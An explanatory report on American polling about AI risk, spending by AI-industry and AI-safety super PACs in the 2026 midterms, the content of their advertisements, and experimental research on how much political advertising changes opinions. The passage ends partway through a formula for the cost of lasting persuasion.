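# How Paid Advertising and Short-Form Social Media Shape Public Views on AI Risk

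## Public opinion on AI risk and the terms used to study persuasion

AI risk is a loose name for the harms people expect from artificial intelligence. These range from job loss and fraud to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or that humans permanently lose control of it. AI companies, their investors, campaigners for stricter safeguards and some foreign operators now pay to influence what the public believes about these risks through advertisements and through short videos on platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

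Their messages reach people in three ways. An advertiser can buy space on television or in a social media feed and control every word of the ad. A sponsor can pay a creator, someone who has built a following by posting original videos or other content, to make the case in the creator's own voice, sometimes without telling followers about the payment. And any post about AI, paid or unpaid, can spread through feed ranking, the automated selection and ordering of the posts each user sees. These methods overlap, since a sponsored video usually has to compete with other posts in a ranked feed.

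### American opinion in late 2026

Most of the people who see these messages already worry about AI. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view and 8% thought development was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too fast (76% to 54%). This party gap is less settled than the overall figure, because YouGov (2026) found a smaller one when it asked a similar question at the turn of June, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying "too quickly".

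Quinnipiac University asked a blunter question in September: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), an article on the website Our World in Data.

Roser compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways to see whether such negative results depend on the wording. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. Each survey used a probability sample, meaning that the pollster picked people at random, by telephone number or mostly by postal address, instead of letting anyone sign up. Sign-up polls can mislead. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth; when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample, 3% agreed. Gallup's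 *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* give fuller figures for two of the surveys Roser compared.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm, more good or equal amounts | 39% | 9% |
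| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Effect on the US over the next decade | 42% | 17% |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned, more excited or equally both | 52% | 9% |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

Question wording changes the size of the gap considerably. Quinnipiac and Gallup both asked people to weigh harm against good, but 52% of Gallup's respondents chose "equal amounts", and only 9% gave a positive answer, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's poll. The two questions differed in other ways too (Quinnipiac's was about people's day-to-day lives), so the middle answer may not explain the whole difference. Still, much of the approval of AI seems to be mild enough that people choose a middle answer when one is offered.

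Opinion on AI varies by region, so American figures are a poor guide to opinion in Asia or Latin America. In its 2026 survey of 32 countries, the polling company Ipsos found people in those two regions more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35% of Americans called AI's effect on society today negative, 10% called it positive, and a majority called it mixed.

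### The trend since 2021

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans every year whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results by year and age.

| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
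| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the national rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The national figure has barely moved since, but only because two age groups went in opposite directions: concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points after 2023, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell by 12. (Pew's 2021 question spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. Pew treats the answers as one series all the same.)

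In 2023, 40% of Americans told Gallup that AI does more harm than good. That share fell to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac's figure for harm in daily life rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over roughly the same year, the national rise was 8 points in Gallup's polling and only 2 in Pew's. One possible reason for the difference is that Pew asks about a feeling, while the other two ask about harm. People who had felt uneasy for years may only recently have begun to expect harm.

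Answers to Pew's own questions about consequences fit that guess. The share of adults who expect AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, and among those under 30 it rose from 61% to 73%. Another Pew survey, of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, found sharp increases in the shares who expect AI to harm the environment and school education. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults drove both increases. Polls like these measure changes in opinion but can't show whether a campaign caused them.

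### Awareness, worry, support for rules and salience

People who quote polls on AI often conflate four things that pollsters measure separately. A message can change any one of them without changing the others.

Awareness is how much people have heard about AI or feel they know about it. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 70% called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026), which used a different scale, found no rise, with 45% saying in March 2026 that they knew a great deal or a good amount, compared with 47% a year earlier. Respondents rated their own knowledge in both surveys, so neither result is strong evidence of what they actually know. Use is easier to measure. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33% in 2024 on a slightly different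 question. Familiarity with AI has not brought approval. Adults under 30 are especially likely to use it, yet 48% of them expect it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over.

How much worry a poll finds depends partly on the question. Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were about AI causing human extinction, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned. The magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 how likely that outcome was. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% called it likely. The two results are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sensibly be very concerned about it. Roser reads the 73% as belief that a risk exists, which is fair if it isn't taken to mean that people believe catastrophe is coming.

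Poll results also depend on whether respondents can answer "not sure". Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's surveys of AI, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some AI questions when Pew offers it. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about the pace of AI development, 16% chose "not sure", 63% "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Nearly all of AP-NORC's respondents gave an opinion on the pace. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". The "too fast" share is almost the same in both polls, which suggests that it is the most reliable part of the result.

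Support for rules is a view about what the government should do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. Yet 67% of the people Gottfried and colleagues surveyed had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI.

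Poll respondents can also agree with a goal without giving anything up. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which support for a new data center nearby fell from 37% to 23% if it would add $5 to the monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The 65% support for more regulation might not hold up any better if an advertisement attached a cost to it.

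Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they decide what to do or how to vote, whichever side they take. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it off that list, which means that more than nine in ten of those who think extinction likely would put other issues first when voting. This also implies that most of the 6% who ranked AI highly did so for some other reason. A campaign could use this gap without changing anyone's mind about AI if it could get people who are already worried to vote on that concern.

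The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of AI, found that existential risk worried people less than job loss and effects on relationships. Practical problems also came first in the later Politico poll, where the top concern was higher electricity costs for 29%, blackouts for 24% and job loss for 21%. But in the later AP-NORC survey, about as many respondents called human control of AI a high priority as said the same of protecting workers. The difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. AP-NORC let people rate every goal as highly as they liked, whereas a question about the single biggest concern forces a choice, and people tend to choose immediate problems such as bills over a distant catastrophe. "Human control" is also a broader idea than extinction, since a person might want it only to keep software from deciding on loans or job applications.

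### Where people get their news

Pollsters mostly ask where people get news in general, and figures for news about AI are scarce. In Pew's 2025 data, 53% of US adults at least sometimes got news from social media. One in five adults regularly got news on TikTok, as did 43% of those under 30. A 2024 Pew study found that 21% of adults, and 37% of those under 30, regularly got news from news influencers, defined as people with at least 100,000 followers who post regularly about current events.

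AI products have also become a source of information. Gottfried and colleagues found that 13% of adults get news from chatbots and 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. In an AP-NORC poll before the November 2026 midterm elections, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

Adults under 30 rely most on short video and creators, and their concern about AI has grown fastest since 2023. Their media habits may not explain that growth, because they also use AI more than older adults do and have most of their working lives ahead of them.

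### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers test whether a message changed anyone's opinion by comparing people who received it with similar people who did not. The difference in opinion between the two groups is the persuasion effect.

Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people online and splits them at random into two groups of 1,000. One group watches a 30-second video that warns about AI, and the other watches a video about gardening. The researcher then asks everyone whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. In the gardening group, 500 people (50%) say yes, compared with 540 (54%) in the warning group. The persuasion effect is the difference between these two percentages, which is 4 percentage points. An advocate could also correctly call it an 8% increase, since 540 is 8% more than 500, but this makes the same result sound twice as big.

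This design is a survey experiment, a study that randomly assigns messages to people within a questionnaire and compares their answers. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because the groups can differ in age, politics or anything else only by chance. Even so, chance differences can leave considerable uncertainty. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 points either way, so the true effect in the example could be anything from slightly below zero to a little over 8 points.

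Researchers often ask people to answer on a numerical scale instead of yes or no, and the scales differ between studies. To compare results, they express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how far answers spread around their average. Suppose the 2,000 people also rate their worry about AI from 0 to 100, with an SD of 25. If the gardening group averages 60 and the warning group 65, the effect is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2 SD. A difference of 0.3 on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 is also 0.2 SD.

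People in a survey experiment have agreed to watch the video, but on a phone they might scroll past it in a second. A field experiment accounts for this by randomly changing what people see in ordinary life, such as the posts in their feed or the accounts they follow. Suppose the researcher puts the video in the feeds of 1,000 people picked at random and keeps it out of the feeds of another 1,000, and only 250 of the first group watch it. If watching moves opinion by 4 percentage points, as before, 10 more people say yes in the first group than in the second (510 against 500). The average effect across the whole first group is 1 percentage point.

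That smaller figure is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to get the message, including those who never saw it. Dividing it by the share who watched (1 ÷ 0.25) gives the 4-point effect on watchers, provided the video had no effect on the people who scrolled past. Comparing the 250 watchers directly with the 750 others would be misleading, because people who stop for a video about AI probably already cared about the subject. The 1-point figure better measures what a sponsor gets for paying to put the video in a thousand feeds.

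## Who pays for political advertising about AI and what the advertisements say

AI companies, executives and investors spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through two rival networks of super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and a single national law on AI that would override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot.

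AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) puts ad spending in House and Senate races above $4 billion, so the super PACs' $79 million would be under 2% of that total even if all of it had gone on advertising.

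Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign finance, so anyone can trace much of this money from donor to advertisement. The money is hardest to trace at the nonprofit in each network, which doesn't have to name its donors.

### Leading the Future and its donors

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that it had amassed $100 million and aimed to unseat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. But its FEC filing for that year showed receipts of $50.3 million, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. Four people had given $50 million of that, at $12.5 million each: Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI; his wife, Anna; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

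Andreessen and Horowitz gave the same amounts again in February 2026. Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would do the same, but in June Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that the couple had no plans to give more, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. News reports often describe the network as linked to OpenAI, but Brockman called the donation personal, and OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". In July, some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC.

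Published totals for the money Leading the Future has raised differ by about $50 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker of FEC data, shows $75.1 million raised by the lead committee, or $80.8 million with its affiliates. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for the research group Bellingcat, gives $125 million. The lower figure fits the other evidence better. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports receipts of $50.3 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, about $75 million in total. Koltai also found that the committee had paid out about $52 million, which would leave roughly $23 million, close to the "just over $20M" that Stan reports after the election. The higher figure may count the founders' $50 million twice,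 once under their own names and once under their firm's.

In April 2026 the network announced an even higher total, saying that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. Some of the difference may be money that went to its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, and some may be pledges donors hadn't yet paid.

Leading the Future passes most of its money on. It sent $20 million each to two affiliates, Think Big, which advertises to Democratic voters, and American Mission, which advertises to Republicans. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, complained to the FEC that each affiliate had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint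 Says* (2026). By late October payments to the two corporations had passed $30 million, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. The complaint alleges that the arrangement conceals which companies make the ads and send the messages. Super PACs still report separately which candidates the money helped.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

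Public First Action, the nonprofit at the top of the Public First network, has received $40 million from Anthropic. According to Koltai's figures from FEC filings, it gave $24.3 million to three super PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, and $1 million to Public First PAC, which works with both parties. Public First PAC then sent another $4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values.

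People who work in AI gave Public First PAC much of its money. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave Public First Action millions of dollars on condition that the money not be spent on elections. This is consistent with the $24.3 million in transfers if the election money came from other donors or from gifts without the condition. Even a strict condition has a limited effect, because a gift that pays for an organisation's other work frees up its remaining money for elections.

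The table combines figures from Koltai, Citation Needed and Axios.

| Organisation | Role | Money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Lead super PAC of the industry-backed network | $75.1m raised, about $52m paid out |
| Think Big | Super PAC for Democratic voters | $18.7m spent |
| American Mission | Super PAC for Republican voters | $16.3m spent |
| Building the Future | Super PAC for candidates who support data centres | $2.5m spent |
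| Build American AI | Nonprofit for issue advertising | About $50m in cash when it began its data-centre campaign |
| Public First Action | Lead nonprofit of the network for stronger safeguards | $40m from Anthropic |
| Jobs and Democracy | Super PAC for Democratic voters | $19.4m from Public First Action and Public First PAC |
| Defending Our Values | Super PAC for Republican voters | $8.2m from the same two sources |

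Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has its own political committees. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an online tracker, lists Forge the Future in Texas, which received $1.37 million from Meta in February 2026, and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. A later version of the tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), put Meta's spending at only $1.9 million by 22 June. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* links another group, Innovation Council Action, to an AI adviser to President Trump. It is a "dark money" group, which can spend on politics without naming its donors, so FEC filings reveal little about who funds it.

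AI companies and their backers have donated far more than the super PACs have spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million in donations before the midterms from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from a few individuals. That total includes donations to nonprofits, whose spending the public mostly can't see.

### Which races the money went to

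In early March 2026 the online tracker showed election spending of $11.3 million by Leading the Future and $3 million by Public First. By 22 June the figures were $26.3 million and $18.9 million, so Leading the Future had gone from spending nearly four times as much as Public First to about 1.4 times as much. AI safety groups were still "far behind industry fundraising", as Axios wrote after the second-quarter filings.

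One contest accounts for most of that change. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, which regulates AI, ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the two networks. On either count, AI super PACs spent more than a quarter of their midterm money on this one House primary. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

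Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Democrats, nearly all of it against Bores, and nothing against Republicans, according to Citation Needed. It spread its support much more widely, spending $18.8 million for Republicans and $10.6 million for Democrats. The most support, $5.2 million, went to Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina. The network spent an average of about $500,000 on each of 48 other candidates.

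The party balance also varied by state. Leading the Future says it backs candidates from both parties. But The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by mid-March the group had spent only in support of Republicans in Texas, and that American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending in the state's congressional races.

Both networks spent much less on the general election than on the primaries. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending, and The Intercept reports $8.5 million for the general election as of late October. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash, so it wasn't short of money.

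Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had pulled back because they realised how unpopular AI had become. But Sledge also suggested on The Intercept's podcast that the groups may be backing candidates in safe seats to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", which would never have required them to fight close races. The spending pattern fits both explanations, but the second better explains the many small sums that went to likely winners.

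### What the candidate advertisements said

Voters who saw these ads would often have had no way to tell that they came from people with an interest in AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for and against candidates and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. The examples in the investigation come from Google's Ads Transparency Center, a public archive that shows who bought an ad, and cover 1 January to 23 October 2026. The analysis covers only online video, so it can't show whether television ads or leaflets mentioned AI more often.

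Koltai also found that each network ran opposite partisan messages for different voters. Leading the Future funded both Think Big and American Mission. In Utah, Think Big told Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", the movement that supports President Trump. In Texas, American Mission praised Chris Gober to Republicans as a "MAGA warrior". Two Public First affiliates also ran ads in Texas, which appeared to support or criticise Trump depending on the audience. Defending Our Values backed the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, while Jobs and Democracy backed the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four ads mentioned AI.

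NBC News reported that the networks' first ads, for primaries in Texas and North Carolina, did not mention AI. An ad for Val Hoyle, a Democratic member of Congress from Oregon, praised her in terms almost any donor could have used: "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down." ArcaMax, which carried a report on the AI-funded ads in June, described the text as so generic that AI might almost have written it.

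The attack on Bores was more specific, but it was about immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data analysis company, and Think Big's ads accused the candidate of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations", according to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*. (ICE is the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants.) Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, is a donor to Leading the Future, the network behind the ads.

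### Why a group with an AI agenda advertises on other subjects

Election ads have to win votes, and The Argument's poll showed that very few voters rank AI among their top issues. An ad about deportations or drug companies is therefore more likely to decide a Democratic primary than one about whether federal law should override state AI rules.

Industry-backed groups also have reason to avoid the subject because most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, and an ad praising a candidate for wanting light regulation could lose votes. This can't be the whole explanation, because Public First's affiliates also left AI out of their Texas ads, even though its position is much closer to majority opinion. Both networks have reason to talk about other issues because AI is a low priority for voters.

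Legislators may be the audience that matters most to these groups. The two largest AI groups had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates by the end of June, and CNBC (2026) says they aim to influence the first national law to regulate AI. Leading the Future took its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. The two share a strategist, and The Intercept (2026) notes that Andreessen Horowitz also funds Fairshake. Sledge describes the model as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour unwelcome regulation and rewarding allies or potential allies in both parties.

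*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes one part of the crypto groups' method as a "back the winners" strategy, in which they spread fairly small sums across races that their candidates were always going to win. The ads make little difference to the results, but they reward loyalty and let the groups advertise a high success rate. White argues that much of the groups' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of this apparent dominance.

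Punishing some politicians with attack ads also influences others who are never targeted. Suppose a member of Congress who expects a difficult primary next year is about to vote on a bill that would override state AI laws. Even if voters in the district don't care about the bill, the member has reason to worry that voting against it will bring $8 million of ads about immigration.

Some weak testimony suggests that the threat has worked. *The Influence Machine* cites an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, in which unnamed contacts in Washington said that members of Congress were being advised against taking pro-safety positions. The newsletter's readers therefore get the claim third-hand. The New York primary is evidence against this, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and won. Leading the Future may have helped defeat an opponent without making that opponent's position less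 attractive to candidates.

The $79 million is therefore a poor measure of how hard anyone tried to change public opinion about AI. Voters in Texas learn nothing about AI risk from an ad calling Gober a "MAGA warrior", and an election won with that ad isn't evidence that they accept the industry's case. If the spending affected opinion on AI, it was probably through news coverage and opponents' use of it. Bores told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In South Carolina, after the industry's money went to ads for Graham, her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, made the industry an issue by calling her "Data Center Darline".

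### Advertising about AI itself

Leading the Future set up the nonprofit Build American AI in 2025 to run issue advertising, which is paid messaging about a policy or subject rather than the election of a candidate. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported, from a person familiar with the plans, that the nonprofit would spend eight figures (at least $10 million) on advertising by the following spring. It mainly called for federal regulation in place of separate state rules. The leaders of Leading the Future promised to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and to challenge what they called misinformation from "ideological groups".

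This campaign did try to change what people think of AI, but it also promoted national regulation over state regulation, and viewers could accept one message without the other. A viewer might come to expect more jobs from AI and still want the state government to regulate it, while someone who dislikes AI might prefer one national set of rules to fifty state ones. A poll limited to whether AI does more harm than good would miss changes in views about who should regulate it.

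Build American AI presents itself as a popular movement as well as an advertiser. Its evidence for "grassroots" support included a mailing list built mostly through paid ads, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. People who sign up after seeing an ad may sincerely agree with it, but their number depends partly on how much advertising the group buys. Transformer found a similar problem in Public First Action's claim to be fighting "Big Tech", because the group's only disclosed donor was Anthropic, a very large technology company.

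In August 2026 Build American AI began a campaign about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. It had about $50 million in cash and planned to spend millions in battleground states, beginning with Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The money was for advertising, local organising, research, press work and public education, so only part of the $50 million would go to advertising. The group planned to expand the campaign as state legislatures drafted bills for 2027.

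Filings show the source of very little of this money. Transformer found that Build American AI had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, about 1% of what it later held. The rest may have come from the same few donors or from others, and the law doesn't require the group to disclose which.

The data-centre campaign promoted something unpopular. In a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. The group behind the campaign conceded much of the objection. It argued that the country should build what it needs to lead in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment, and it praised the approach of Texas governor Greg Abbott, who wanted companies to pay for their own infrastructure. This argument was sensible, because support for a nearby data centre fell sharply in the Politico poll once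 it came with a higher energy bill.

Such a promise addresses only one part of AI risk. People persuaded by the ads that a data centre won't raise their electricity bills may accept the building and still expect AI to take jobs or escape human control. If the campaign works, it would first change answers to survey questions about construction and local permits, and perhaps never change answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement.

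Build American AI said in August that it was focusing on issues rather than particular races, but it was also launching Building the Future, the super PAC for candidates who support data centres. Building the Future began running ads in mid-October and joined American Mission in supporting Graham. The same organisation can thus pay for a message about electricity bills in Ohio and launch a super PAC that supports a Senate candidate in South Carolina. Its rivals have a similar choice, because they can still buy issue advertising with money that Anthropic bars from use in elections.

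## How much advertising changes opinions

Most research on whether advertising changes opinions has tested ads for election candidates, because campaigns will pay to find out which of their ads work. In a survey, watching one ad typically shifts people's opinions by one or two percentage points. In ordinary life the effect is much smaller, and some very large experiments have failed to detect any.

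### One viewing in a survey

The largest collection of tests comes from Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 of its survey experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, covering 617 video ads by 51 campaigns and about 500,000 respondents. Swayable randomly showed each respondent either a campaign ad or a public service video on a subject such as smoking, then asked how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues converted the answers to a 0–100 scale.

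| Elections | Average effect of one ad | Spread between ads (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018, offices below president | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

(The article's text gives the 2018 spread as 1.5 points; the table uses the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.)

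Persuasion research is often skewed because tests that found no effect go unpublished. Hewitt and colleagues avoided this problem because Swayable gave them every experiment that met their criteria. However, all the ads supported Democrats or attacked Republicans, and the 2018 average is less reliable than the other two. Some surveys that year let people answer "no opinion", and people who had watched the public service video chose it more often than those who had watched a political ad, probably because they didn't recognise the candidates. Dropping these answers from the analysis left the two groups slightly different.

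Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found similar results for the 2016 presidential election in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small*. They tested 49 ads on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, seeing one ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Attack ads had about as much effect as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all responded weakly.

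That last result is evidence against a common explanation for small average effects, which is that ads strongly persuade some people and repel others. It also suggests that campaigns can't easily find a formula for better ads. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants record features of each ad, including its tone, messenger, emotional appeal and use of facts. Together these features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on voting, depending on the election, and features that seemed to help in 2018 did not help in 2020.

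### Whole campaigns in the field

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 field experiments and added nine new ones. Its best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on whom people vote for in a general election was zero. This is limited evidence about advertising, because most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls or post. Hewitt and colleagues point out that only one published experiment in the collection tested television ads for a candidate.

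Critics also objected that field experiments show people too few ads. One pollster compared them to giving people a single potato chip and then checking their health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) covers a program that showed people far more. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It targeted about 1.7 million voters who might plausibly change their minds and withheld the ads from 288,000 similar voters, chosen at random. The ads appeared in each targeted voter's feeds an average of 754 times.

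Turnout in the two groups differed by 0.06 points, which is effectively zero. The ads raised turnout by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The gap between these two effects is less likely to be due to chance than either effect alone. The experiment provides little evidence about opinion, because voting records show whether people voted but not which candidate they chose. The ads could have made someone dislike Trump without changing whether that person voted.

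*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing political ads changed people's opinions. In the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced political ads with other ads in the feeds of randomly chosen participants. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Facebook users whose feeds stayed the same received an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on views of Trump, political knowledge, polarisation, donations or turnout, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately.

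Even with an experiment of this size, the results only rule out a change in views of Trump larger than 0.024 SD. Hewitt and colleagues treat 1.5 percentage points of vote choice as 0.03 SD, so 0.024 SD is roughly 1.2 points by the same conversion. Six weeks of ads could therefore have changed opinion about as much as one viewing does in a survey, and Allcott and colleagues could have missed it.

Campaigns also used Facebook mainly for purposes other than persuasion. Of the presidential ads that participants received, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade, and most of the ads went to people who already supported the party. A group that wants to reassure undecided people about data centres would choose different ads and a different audience. The experiment therefore shows that the political advertising of 2020 had little effect on Facebook users' opinions, but not that advertising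 on Facebook can't persuade people.

### Why the effect shrinks and how fast it fades

Part of the gap comes from people who would scroll past an ad in a feed but watch it to the end in a survey. Survey respondents also give their opinions within minutes, before they have had time to forget the ad or see the other side's reply. Aggarwal and colleagues add that some respondents may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly.

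Ads could have a much smaller effect in real life than in surveys. When Hewitt and colleagues sorted the 2020 answers on offices below president into for and against, instead of using the 0–100 scale, the average survey effect was 1.51 points. They estimated the equivalent effect in the field at 0.015 points, about a hundredth as large. This ratio is a rough guide, because they compared their survey average with a field estimate and didn't test the same ads in both settings.

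The best-known evidence that advertising's effects fade comes from the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which Governor Rick Perry's campaign let the researchers randomly vary when and how heavily its television ads ran in each area. They interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day. Support for Perry rose strongly where the ads were running, but most of the gain had gone about a week later. Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern in their collection. Campaigning months before an election had an effect when researchers measured it straight away, but the effect had faded by election day.

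Candidates can respond to this fading by advertising late, although Aggarwal and colleagues note that ads tend to do less in the final weeks, when voters have already heard a lot and most have made up their minds. Fading is a worse problem for groups that want to change opinion on AI, because they often have no single date to aim for. If Build American AI reassures people about data centres in January, the effect may have worn off by the time a legislature votes in May, so the group would have to keep paying for ads or be lucky with its timing.

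### What a lasting change costs

A sponsor can combine price, effect and fading in one calculation:

cost per lasting change of opinion = cost per person reached ÷ (effect × share of the effect that lasts)

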